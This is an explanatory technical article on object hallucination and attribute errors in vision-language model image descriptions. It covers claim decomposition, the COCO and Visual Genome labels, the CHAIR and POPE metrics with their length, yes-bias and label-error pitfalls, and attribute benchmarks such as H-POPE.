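# Object hallucination and attribute errors in image descriptions: how they differ, how each is measured, and what each shows

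## How a description is broken into claims and checked

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and describe scenes to someone who cannot see them. The text can be wrong about the image in two main ways. The model may name an object that is not there, such as a cat in an empty corner, which is an object hallucination. Or it may name an object that is there but get its colour, material, count, state or position wrong, such as by calling a brown dog black, which is an attribute error.

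Object hallucinations and attribute errors both appear in fluent, confident prose. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to split the description into claims small enough to be true or false, determine what the image shows, and choose a way of counting. The choices at each step affect the final number.

### From image to text

Most current models have three parts. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes this layout in an open model of the same name. An image encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A connecting layer, or projector, converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the projector joins the lists from four neighbouring patches and passes them through a small two-layer network. The language model then uses the converted patches and the user's request to write the answer.

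It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the general formula, which for a text of only three tokens comes to:

$$P(w_1 w_2 w_3 \mid \text{image}) = P(w_1 \mid \text{image}) \times P(w_2 \mid \text{image}, w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid \text{image}, w_1, w_2)$$

Here *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the tokens in the order the model writes them, and each further token adds one more factor. The probability of each token depends on the image and on all the text before it. After "a laptop, a keyboard and a", the word "mouse" is likely whether or not the picture contains one. Researchers call this expectation, which comes from text patterns alone, the language prior.

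The encoder can also lose information. According to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), common encoders trained to match images with captions keep the high-level meaning of a picture but discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. The paper states this as background and does not test it. If it is true, the encoder may keep enough detail to identify an umbrella but not enough to tell whether it is open.

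Not every model follows the three-part layout. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch along with the language model, and that some other recent models have no encoder. In their controlled comparison, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one. Models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, even after the researchers enlarged the language model by 0.4 billion parameters, the size of the encoder.

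### From text to claims

Descriptions are checked one claim at a time. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines a claim as a statement that can be checked against the image and cannot be divided into smaller statements that are themselves true or false. The method was designed to check generated images against their prompts, but the same division works for a description of a photograph. For example, "a blue motorcycle" contains two claims, that there is a motorcycle and that it is blue. If the only question is "is there a blue motorcycle?", a "no" could mean either that the motorcycle is missing or that the colour is wrong.

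For example, a photograph shows two closed red umbrellas and one brown dog lying under a wooden table. A model describes it like this: "A black dog stands next to a wooden table. There are three open red umbrellas, and a cat in the corner." Those two sentences contain 12 claims.

| No. | Claim | Kind | Against the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a dog | existence | true |
| 2 | There is a table | existence | true |
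| 3 | There are umbrellas | existence | true |
| 4 | There is a cat | existence | false |
| 5 | The dog is black | colour | false: brown |
| 6 | The dog is standing | state | false: lying |
| 7 | The dog is next to the table | position | false: under it |
| 8 | The table is wooden | material | true |
| 9 | The umbrellas are three in number | count | false: two |
| 10 | The umbrellas are open | state | false: closed |
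| 11 | The umbrellas are red | colour | true |
| 12 | The cat is in the corner | position of an absent object | there is no cat |

Some of these lines reflect a decision about how to split or classify claims. "Three" appears as one claim about the number of umbrellas, not as three claims that an umbrella exists. "Next to the table" appears as an attribute of the dog, although Cho and colleagues would file it as a relation between two objects. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) puts an object's number and location at the object level, along with its type. *ZINA* (2025) gives human annotators separate labels for attributes, numbers and spatial relations. So two published rates of "attribute hallucination" may not cover the same mistakes.

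Claim 12, about the cat's position, is hard to score because it depends on claim 4, which is false. Under the rules of Cho and colleagues, the checker asks about the colour of a motorcycle, for example, only if there is a motorcycle. It would therefore skip the question about the cat's position and count claim 12 as neither right nor wrong.

Claims that an object exists often make up less than half of the claims in a description. In 160 image prompts that Cho and colleagues annotated by hand, 40.9% of the items were entities, 23.5% were attributes and 24.3% were relations. The rest described the picture as a whole.

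Researchers now usually have a language model split the description into claims, following written rules. The prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026) requires one fact per claim, replaces pronouns with the things they refer to, and drops remarks such as "a serene backdrop" that can't be verified from the image. It also removes hedges, so "possibly a cat" becomes "there is a cat." This makes checking simpler, but a model gets no credit for hedging. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps "black-and-white dog" as one claim, because separate claims that the dog is black and that it is white would contradict each other.

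Methods vary a lot in how well they split text into single facts. On a sample of 30 prompts, expert judges found that 96.5% of the questions from Cho and colleagues' method covered a single fact, compared with 3.9% for an older question generator.

### Ground truth

Researchers check each claim against a record of what the image contains, called the ground truth. For objects, the usual source is COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs that paid online workers helped label for *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014). Eight workers went over each image, and a category counted as present if any one of them marked it. Other workers then marked and outlined the individual objects, which removed false marks. The released labels that researchers use cover 80 of the 91 categories the team chose.

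The aim was to label every instance of every category, so if a description mentions an object from one of these categories and the image has no label for it, the object is probably hallucinated. The 80 categories include dogs, cats, dining tables and umbrellas, so COCO-style labels would settle claims 1 to 4 in the example, and counting the outlined umbrellas would settle claim 9. The labels would not help to check the colour of the dog or the mention of a lamp, which is not one of the 80 categories.

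Attribute labels come mostly from Visual Genome and datasets built on it. To create *Visual Genome*, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) had people write short descriptions of image regions, about 42 per image, and extracted objects, attributes and relationships from the phrases. "Yellow fire hydrant" yields a hydrant and the attribute yellow. An attribute is recorded only if someone mentioned it, and people rarely mention attributes that an object lacks, such as a hydrant not being wet. *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild* (Pham, Kafle and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.73 attribute labels per object in Visual Genome and no negative labels. If a dog is labeled only "brown", the labels can't be used to check a claim that it is standing.

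Pham and colleagues built a dataset called VAW to fill part of this gap. It covers 620 attributes and 260,895 objects, with 392,978 labels for attributes that an object has and 534,701 for attributes that it lacks. Most of the negative labels came from further rounds of annotation, but some came from phrases that single out one object among several. If "the red umbrella" picks out one umbrella, the others are labeled "not red". The average object still has only 3.56 labels out of a possible 620, or less than 1%.

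Labels can also be wrong or too narrow. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) checked 20 cases in which a model called an object steel and the VAW label disagreed. They found that 18 of the objects did look metallic. Removing such cases cut the measured error rate for "steel" from 45.5% to 4.5%. The same check did not change the error rates for "rubber", "paper" and "leather", so the model, rather than the labels, was wrong in those cases.

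Some researchers don't use fixed labels. Hu and colleagues split a detailed human description into claims and mark each one as supported, contradicted or missing in the model's text. A sentence in the model's text that matches nothing in the human description counts as neither right nor wrong, because the person who wrote the description may have left that detail out. In *FaithScore*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) use a second model to judge each claim directly against the image. This removes the need for annotation, but the judge makes mistakes; the best of the seven they tried was right about 85% of the time.

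### Free descriptions and yes/no questions

In a free description test, the model describes the image and the tester checks the text. CHAIR, a metric from 2018, checks objects this way. In a yes/no test, the tester picks an object or attribute and asks the model whether it is in the image, as POPE does for objects with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?"

The main difference is that in a free description the model chooses which claims to make, so a short, cautious text leaves little room for error. A test that asks for only one sentence will also miss much of the contradicted content that appears later in long captions. Across six models, Hu and colleagues found that such content was about ten percentage points more common in the middle half of long captions than in the opening quarter, because models add finer detail there.

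With yes/no questions, every model answers the same list, and nobody has to split prose into claims or interpret it. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which uses equal numbers of present and absent objects and deliberately leaves out attributes. Zhang and colleagues applied the format to attributes, asking "Is the [object] [attribute]?" and taking the answers from VAW. The drawback is that a question can raise an idea the model would never have brought up unprompted.

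Results may not carry over from one format to the other. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) changed how a model distributes its attention over its input, which sharply reduced its wrong "yes" answers but affected other kinds of output much less.

### The basic measures

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, and the right answer is "yes" for 50 of them. The model says "yes" to 45 of those 50 and to 15 of the other 50. The formulas below are the standard ones, which Chen and colleagues also list, plus the false-positive rate and yes-bias.

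| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all answers that are right | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Precision | share of "yes" answers that are right | 45 of 60 = 75% |
| Recall | share of true claims that the model accepts | 45 of 50 = 90% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 81.8% |
| False-positive rate | share of false claims that the model accepts | 15 of 50 = 30% |
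| Yes-bias | share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions where "yes" is right | 60% − 50% = 10 points |

Only some of these measures work for free descriptions. Precision, the share of the model's claims that are true, is one of them, and Jing and colleagues use essentially that as their score. Recall needs a list of everything worth mentioning. A false-positive rate needs a fixed set of false claims for the model to accept or reject, which a free description does not supply.

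F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. But a model that says "yes" too often can still get a misleadingly high F1. On a balanced test, a model that answers "yes" to everything gets 50% accuracy, 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%, even though its false-positive rate is 100%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023, did this on two of the three versions of POPE.

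Later models also show yes-bias. *VaPR* (2025) reports a clear lean towards "yes" in versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, as well as in the older LLaVA-1.5. Chan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on each of three sets of questions where "yes" was right only about half the time.

The choice of measure matters because F1 can stay the same while a model accepts more false claims. Zhang and colleagues tested the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2,992 questions about colour. It had an F1 of 73.7% and accepted 33.8% of the false claims. After they applied a published correction meant to weaken the language prior, F1 was still 73.7%, but the model accepted 38.0% of the false claims.

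## Claiming an object that is not there

An object hallucination is a claim that an image contains an object that is not there. In the example of the dog and the umbrellas, only the cat is an object hallucination. The model also got the dog's colour and posture wrong, but those are attribute errors because the photograph does show a dog.

Omission is a different failure, in which the object is there but the description leaves it out. If the model had never mentioned the table, its description would have been less complete, but the omission would not have made any sentence false. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) set omission aside in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* because a caption is a summary, which nobody expects to list everything in a scene. They also cite evidence that human judges in a captioning challenge put correctness ahead of specificity, while visually impaired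 readers differed over whether they wanted correct captions or fuller ones.

An image doesn't always show whether an object is there. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish intrinsic object hallucinations, which the image contradicts, from extrinsic ones, which it can neither confirm nor rule out. Claiming there is a cat in a plainly empty corner is an intrinsic hallucination, while claiming there is a phone inside a closed handbag is extrinsic, since the phone may well be there. The standard tests don't make this distinction because they compare each claim with a list of known objects and count the phone as hallucinated if it is not on the list.

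According to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers first used "hallucination" for absent objects and later extended it to wrong attributes, wrong relations or any inaccuracy. The paper covers only absent objects in captions, partly because they have the clearest ground truth. Li and colleagues made the same choice when they designed POPE, and left the "number, attributes, and positions of the object for future work".

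### How CHAIR works

Rohrbach and colleagues built CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) because the usual caption scores measure how closely a model's sentence resembles sentences that people wrote, and a sentence can score well while naming something that isn't in the image. In their opening example, one model wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. Another model wrote only that she was talking on a cell phone. The caption with the nonexistent bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a common similarity score, and the correct one scored 0.54.

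The procedure needs no human judge once the labels exist:

1. Split the caption into words and turn plurals into singulars, so "umbrellas" becomes "umbrella".
2. Look up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO categories. "Player" maps to "person", for example. Words that match no category, such as "corner", drop out.
3. Treat two-word names as units, so that "hot dog" does not put a dog in the caption.
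4. List the objects in the image. Some come from the outlines that COCO's workers drew. The rest come from the reference captions that people wrote for the same image, which go through steps 1 to 3 as well.
5. Mark every object in the model's caption that is missing from that list as hallucinated.

The synonym list keeps correct object names from being counted as hallucinations. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph whose human caption mentions a puppy. Without the list, a model that wrote "dog" would appear to have invented an animal.

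Step 4 uses both COCO's object outlines and its reference captions because each misses some objects. COCO's workers outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables. People call all of these "table", and the captions include such uses. People also leave many objects out of their captions, and the outlines fill those in. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone raised the measured hallucination rate, and that the resulting rate was too high.

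CHAIR then gives two numbers, one per object mention (*i* for instance) and one per caption (*s* for sentence):

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{mentions of any object}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that name an absent object}}{\text{number of captions}}$$

The description of the dog and the umbrellas mentions four objects from COCO's 80 categories: a dog, a table, umbrellas and a cat. One is not in the image, so the per-mention rate is 1 in 4, or 25%, and the caption counts as containing a hallucination. The five other false claims, such as the dog's colour and the number of umbrellas, do not affect either measure. An imaginary lamp would not count either, since COCO has no category for lamps.

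Rohrbach and colleagues applied this to the captioning models of 2018, which wrote a single short sentence per image. Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, and 5.4% to 12.9% of object mentions were hallucinated. The rates usually rose on a harder split of the data, where the test images showed combinations of objects that were not in the training captions. For the TopDown model, the per-caption rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

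Better scores on the usual measures did not always mean fewer invented objects. When researchers trained TopDown to maximise CIDEr directly, its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but its per-caption hallucination rate also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Four years later, Dai and colleagues tested larger models that had learned from millions of image-text pairs. About 10% of the models' captions of COCO images contained a hallucinated object. The best model, at 8.1%, did slightly worse than the best one from 2018. Dai and colleagues also adapted CHAIR to NoCaps, which has many kinds of object that COCO lacks, by grouping its 600 classes into 139 broader categories. On the NoCaps images with unfamiliar objects, the model VinVL hallucinated in 21.2% of captions, compared with 10.0% on COCO.

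### Longer captions, higher scores

The per-caption rate depends heavily on how much a model writes. Suppose that each object mention is false with probability *p*, independently of the others. A caption with *n* mentions is then free of hallucinations with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

$$P(\text{at least one hallucinated object}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each object mention has a 5% chance of being false (*p* = 0.05), a caption that mentions 4 objects has an 18.5% chance of containing a hallucination, and one that mentions 15 has a 53.7% chance. The per-caption rate therefore makes a model that writes the longer captions look almost three times as unreliable as one that writes the shorter captions, even though both have the same error rate per mention.

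In 2023, Li and colleagues found that the wording of a request affected how often LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, hallucinated objects. When they asked for "a short caption", 32.7% of the captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description". The two requests mean nearly the same thing, but the second produced captions that were 41% longer on average.

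Length explains only part of the jump, because LLaVA's per-mention rate also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%. If the number of objects mentioned grew in proportion to length, the formula gives a per-caption rate of roughly 43% at the old per-mention rate and 65% at the new one. The second figure is close to what Li and colleagues measured. Length alone therefore accounts for about a third of the increase, and the rest depends on the higher per-mention rate.

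*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison that supports the same conclusion. LLaVA-1.5, a later model from 2023, received the same prompt and the same 400 images each time, and only the maximum caption length changed.

| Maximum length | Average length | Captions with a hallucinated object | Mentions that are hallucinated |
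|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 49.5 words | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| 80 tokens | 60.8 words | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2 words | 51.3% | 17.9% |

The model always chose its most likely next token, so the shorter captions should be the openings of the longer ones. The per-mention rate can then rise with caption length only if later mentions are false more often. So even the per-mention rate is not a fair way to compare a model that writes one sentence with one that writes a paragraph.

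Such a comparison can be misleading. InstructBLIP, another 2023 model, looked by far the most reliable of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, with hallucinations in only 3.7% of its captions, but those captions were about one-eighth the length of LLaVA's. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 3.1% when InstructBLIP was asked for a short caption and 60.9% when it was asked for a detailed description.

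A model can also lower its CHAIR scores by mentioning fewer objects. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this when they trained InstructBLIP with CHAIR as the only reward. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 60.9% to 14.4%, but coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the captions mentioned, also fell from 71.3% to 20.6%. When they used a reward that also gave credit for coverage, the hallucination rate fell almost as far, to 17.8%, and coverage only dropped to 70.2%. The two trained models have similar CHAIR scores even though their captions are very different, so a CHAIR score should be reported with caption length and coverage.

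Some researchers try to control for length by capping it. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) limits captions to 512 tokens, but a cap that high probably does little. The detailed captions that Nguyen and colleagues got from the untrained InstructBLIP averaged 110 tokens, and the differences that Sandhu and colleagues found all arose below 128 tokens.

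### How POPE works

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the problems with prompts and length. They took 500 COCO images with several labeled objects each and wrote six questions per image, for a total of 3,000. Three of the six name an object that the labels list, and three name one that they don't.

POPE has three versions, which share the same "yes" questions but choose the absent objects for the "no" questions differently. The random version picks them at random from the categories not labelled in the image. The popular version uses the absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset. The adversarial version uses the absent objects that most often appear with the ones in the image, so a photograph of a laptop and a keyboard is likely to come with a question about a mouse. Li and colleagues chose these two harder versions because models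 most often invented objects in captions that were common in the dataset or that usually appeared with the objects in the image.

Their results for two of the 2023 models show the effect. The false-positive rates below follow from the accuracy and recall that they report.

| Version | InstructBLIP: accuracy | InstructBLIP: recall | InstructBLIP: false-positive rate | LLaVA: share of "yes" answers |
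|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 93.9% | 16.5% | 95.4% |
| Popular | 81.4% | 93.9% | 31.2% | 97.4% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 93.3% | 44.6% | 99.1% |

InstructBLIP's accuracy fell by 14 points from the random to the adversarial version. Its recall hardly changed, as expected, because the "yes" questions are the same in both, so nearly all of the fall came from questions about absent objects. On the adversarial version, it wrongly said that almost half of these objects were present. LLaVA answered "yes" to over 95% of the questions in every version, and its accuracy was between 50.8% and 54.4%, barely above chance, so its scores are little evidence of which objects it could recognise.

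Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. When they asked LLaVA the POPE question in four wordings, its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. When they worded the caption request in four ways, its per-mention CHAIR rate ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because LLaVA answered "yes" almost every time, which puts F1 near 66.7% however the question is phrased. A model with more balanced answers would have been a better test.

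Their other check is more convincing. They compared InstructBLIP's and MiniGPT-4's answers with the captions the same models wrote. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and its captions mentioned none of them. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445, and its captions mentioned 5. InstructBLIP also answered "yes" for all 664 objects its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. So at least for these two models, an object the model says is absent is very unlikely to appear in its description.

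POPE has its own technical weakness in the step that converts the model's output to "yes" or "no". Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a shortcut in which the evaluation program compares the model's scores for one "yes" token and one "no" token instead of reading its answer. A model's vocabulary has several versions of each word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. In 9,000 answers, LLaVA-1.5 never produced either of the two versions that this program compared. On the adversarial questions, the program counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes" and reported an F1 of 76.1% instead of 82.2%.

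That 6.1-point difference is larger than the improvement that five of the six papers in Jayakumar and Thilak's survey report for new methods on the adversarial version. The same papers give starting scores for LLaVA-1.5 that range from 73.5% to 82.1%, and none describes how it read the answers. Jayakumar and Thilak don't claim that the shortcut caused this spread, since prompts and numerical precision may have differed too. But POPE scores from two papers are not comparable unless both papers describe how they read the answers.

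### When the labels are wrong

CHAIR and POPE both treat an object as absent if the image's annotations don't include it. If COCO's annotators overlooked a person in the background, both count a model's correct mention of that person as a hallucination. Critics can fairly ask how many of the measured hallucinations are correct mentions of objects the annotators missed.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked POPE's labels in *RePOPE*. Two people looked at all 500 images again and agreed on a new label of yes, no or ambiguous for every question. They found objects that the original workers had missed, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw, but these were rare. Of the official "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The rates were higher on the adversarial version, at 2.2% wrong and 7.3% ambiguous, because an object that usually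 appears with the others in an image is more likely to be there.

The opposite mistake, labeling an absent object as present, was far more common. Among questions with the official answer "yes", that answer was wrong for 9.3% and ambiguous for 13.8%. The labels listed a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The ambiguous cases included teddy bears, which some COCO workers had labeled as bears and others had not.

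The objection is correct, but POPE's larger problem is that it marks some "yes" answers as correct when the object is not there. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and regraded 17 models. On the random version, the number of false "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models. InternVL2.5-26B, for example, went from 60 to 111. On the adversarial version, the same model's count fell from 361 to 317, because missing labels had caused some of its correct "yes" answers to be counted as false.

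The new labels also changed the ranking. By average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first of the 17 models to tenth, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 78B model answers "yes" less often, and under the old labels it lost points for rejecting objects that were not in the picture.

None of these studies reports the same kind of count for CHAIR, and the numbers would not carry over directly because CHAIR's reference captions repair some missing labels and can also add objects that the outlines lack. Changing the source of the labels can change scores considerably. When Li and colleagues replaced COCO's human labels with those of an automatic segmentation program, InstructBLIP's accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE dropped from 74.4% to 62.5%. They attribute the gap between the two sets of scores to the program dividing the image more finely.

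### POPE scores in 2026

Small models now do much better on POPE than models did in 2023. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, has an accuracy of 92.1% on the random version, 89.1% on the popular version and 87.6% on the adversarial version. InstructBLIP scored 74.4% on the adversarial version.

With the original labels, such scores leave little room for improvement. The error rates that Neuhaus and Hein found imply that a viewer who never made a mistake would be marked wrong on about 5.5% of the questions on average, or about 14.5% if the viewer also disagreed with the official answer on every ambiguous question. This viewer would therefore score between 85.5% and 94.5%, and Qwen3-VL-2B's average of 89.6% is already inside that range. A gain of one or two points there may reflect closer agreement with COCO's annotators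 rather than less hallucination.

Ding and Zhang's results support this. They built a system in which Qwen3-VL-2B answers first and a larger model is consulted when the answer looks doubtful. In one set of runs, POPE's official labels marked as wrong 234 answers that the system gave without consulting the larger model. Under the RePOPE labels, 137 of these were right and 41 concerned ambiguous objects, leaving 56 real mistakes. With DeepEyes-7B as the larger model, the full system's accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE rose from 89.0% to 93.7% when Ding and Zhang graded the same answers against RePOPE.

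Models still report absent objects. DeepEyes-7B can zoom in on parts of an image before it answers. Zooming raised its accuracy from 89.5% to 92.1% on the random version but lowered it from 87.3% to 81.8% on the adversarial version. Ding and Zhang observe that a model working from the whole image tends to miss small objects, while one working from a close-up tends to report objects that aren't there.

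Researchers have not settled on one test. *From Pixels to Prompts* describes the usual approach as reporting CHAIR and POPE together with more specific tests. Some researchers have switched to the corrected labels. *Mask What Matters* (2026), for example, uses RePOPE for the COCO questions. That paper's full set of 27,000 POPE questions also draws on two other image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, which Neuhaus and Hein did not relabel.

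## Misdescribing an object that is there

*Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) counts a wrong detail as an attribute error only if the object exists and the model has identified it correctly. The black dog in the earlier example meets both conditions, because the photograph shows a dog and the model called it one, while the cat in the corner meets neither.

A badly chosen question can make it impossible to tell whether the conditions hold. In *Mitigating Hallucinations on Object Attributes using Multiview Images and Negative Instructions*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether people with glasses in a picture wore black clothes, and it wrongly answered "yes". The model may have imagined a person with glasses and black clothes, or it may have seen the right person and got the colour wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore built their own test from portraits of single faces.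 Every question is about a face that is in the picture, so a wrong answer can only be an error about its attributes.

### Colour and material

*SAVAA* (2026) instructs its automatic judge to count a colour word as wrong only if the image contradicts it with high confidence, as when a clearly blue object is called red. For materials, the judge needs unambiguous evidence.

Under that rule, a detail that can't be checked against the image does not count as an error. Wang, He and colleagues (2023) are stricter. In *Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites*, they count it as a hallucination that MiniGPT-4 called a turboprop plane white and blue when its colour was unknown.

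Ground truth usually comes from human labels, such as those in the attribute dataset VAW. Colour names have no exact boundaries, and Pham and colleagues note that annotators often confuse white with beige. A colour word may also describe only part of an object, as in "black mirror", which usually means a mirror with a black frame. Materials are even harder to label, because a photograph shows only the surface and because some material words overlap, so that a wicker chair may also count as wooden.

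### Count

A count claim is scored as false if its number differs from the number of objects that annotators outlined. COCO's outlines miss some objects, so *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes its counts from COCO-ReM, a new annotation of COCO that adds missing objects.

Vague number words need a rule for when they count as errors. "Several umbrellas" is false of a picture with one umbrella and true of a picture with six, but "several" has no agreed lower limit. Even exact numbers can be ambiguous in a yes/no question. If a picture shows three umbrellas, "Are there two umbrellas?" could mean "at least two" or "exactly two". *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by naming the alternative, as in "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?"

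*CounterCount* (2026), which tests how well models count the parts of an object, leaves out yes/no questions because models tend to answer "yes". It uses multiple-choice questions and sentences for the model to complete. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) also groups counting with object existence.

### State and action

A state or action claim is false if the image rules it out. The *SAVAA* judge would mark "running" as wrong for a person who is clearly sitting still. Many claims can't be ruled out this way, because a photograph shows only one instant. A plane on a runway may be about to take off or may have just landed. States also come in degrees, so people can disagree about whether a half-folded umbrella is open.

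Some actions can be recognised only from what surrounds the object. Pham and colleagues point out that it is easier to tell a person is skateboarding by looking at the skateboard, which may lie outside the region labelled as the person. The best attribute recogniser they trained in 2021 scored lower on actions than on colour, material, shape, size or texture.

There is also less material for testing states. The VAW-based questions that Zhang and colleagues wrote cover only 11 state words, compared with 61 colour words and 45 material words.

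### Position

A claim about an object's position can be true from one viewpoint and false from another. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ball near a car, with a woman standing to one side. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of it from the woman's, and to the right of it from the car's. English speakers usually mean the camera's viewpoint if they don't specify one. A checker who follows that convention would mark "to the left of the car" as false, although it is true from the woman's viewpoint.

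Conventions also differ between languages. English speakers treat a ball as if it faced them, so "in front of the ball" means on the near side. Hausa speakers treat the ball as if it faced the same way they do, so its front is on the far side.

Even from a fixed viewpoint, spatial terms can overlap, although left and right exclude each other. Lee and colleagues accept "in front of" for anything within 90 degrees of straight ahead on either side. An object halfway between front and left is therefore both "in front" and "to the left", and neither claim is an error.

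Position labels are also sparse. According to Min and colleagues, Visual Genome records an average of only 1.5 relationships per object, so a relationship missing from the labels may still be present in the image. They instead used SVG, a dataset with complete annotations for each scene.

### Why a false attribute is hard to construct

A tester can write a question about an absent object by picking almost any category that isn't in the image's labels. This doesn't work for attributes, because the labels leave out most of what is true of an object. A dog labeled only "brown" may also be wet, so a test that counts "no" as the right answer to "Is the dog wet?" could mark a correct answer wrong.

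The false attribute has to be one that the true attribute rules out. "Dry" rules out "wet", and "clean" rules out "dirty". Pham and colleagues used this to derive new negative labels from existing positive ones. They sorted attributes into types, such as colour or material, and recorded which attributes of the same type overlap and which exclude each other. For an attribute *a* of type *A*, the negative labels are then

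$$N(a) = \{a' \in A : a' \text{ does not overlap with } a, \text{ or } a' \text{ excludes } a\}$$

An object labeled "wooden" would thus also get the label "not metal", but it would not get the label "not wicker". The relations between attributes came from dictionaries and from how often two attributes appeared together. The method added 5.9 million negative labels to the training data.

Researchers have produced false attributes in other ways. Wang and colleagues had people write all 200 questions in their 2023 test by hand, which limited it to 50 images and 87 questions about attributes. Tan and colleagues had a language model replace each attribute with its opposite, which produced 14,291 false questions about 1,430 faces. Opposites are easy to generate, but many are matters of degree. A description of thick eyebrows would become a question about thin ones, and many eyebrows are in between.

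### How H-POPE works

*H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) extends POPE from objects to attributes. It has two tiers of yes/no questions for each image. The first tier has two questions about objects, and half of the objects asked about are present. The second has four questions about the attributes of a present object, and half of the attributes asked about are true. The images come from COCO, and the attribute labels come from LSA, a collection that merges six datasets.

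The false attributes come from the labels of other objects in the dataset, which works only if an object's own labels list every attribute it has. Pham and Schott therefore kept only colour, material and shape, which are the most frequent attribute types in LSA and have values that typically exclude one another. They left out types such as pattern and orientation.

They also used POPE's random, popular and adversarial methods for choosing absent objects to choose false attributes. They call the adversarial method frequency-based, and they added an image-based one, which borrows an attribute from another object in the same image. For example, if a picture shows a road sign and a green tree, the question is whether the road sign is green.

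The image-based method works only for attributes, because any object taken from the image would actually be in it. This method used 926 images, and the other three methods used 994 each. Pham and Schott tested three models from 2023, each with about seven billion parameters.

| False items | Model | Accuracy: objects | Accuracy: attributes | Accuracy: all | "Yes": objects | "Yes": attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
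| Random | InstructBLIP | 85.8% | 72.2% | 76.8% | 55% | 37% |
| Random | LLaVA | 80.9% | 66.6% | 71.4% | 62% | 51% |
| Random | mPLUG-Owl | 53.8% | 57.2% | 56.0% | 93% | 45% |
| Popular | InstructBLIP | 85.2% | 72.5% | 76.8% | 56% | 34% |
| Popular | LLaVA | 84.6% | 72.4% | 76.5% | 58% | 41% |
| Popular | mPLUG-Owl | 55.5% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 92% | 38% |
| Frequency-based | InstructBLIP | 75.2% | 67.4% | 70.0% | 66% | 38% |
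| Frequency-based | LLaVA | 74.6% | 64.5% | 67.9% | 68% | 48% |
| Frequency-based | mPLUG-Owl | 53.6% | 57.5% | 56.2% | 93% | 42% |
| Image-based | InstructBLIP | 74.3% | 64.1% | 67.5% | 65% | 39% |
| Image-based | LLaVA | 75.1% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 66% | 48% |
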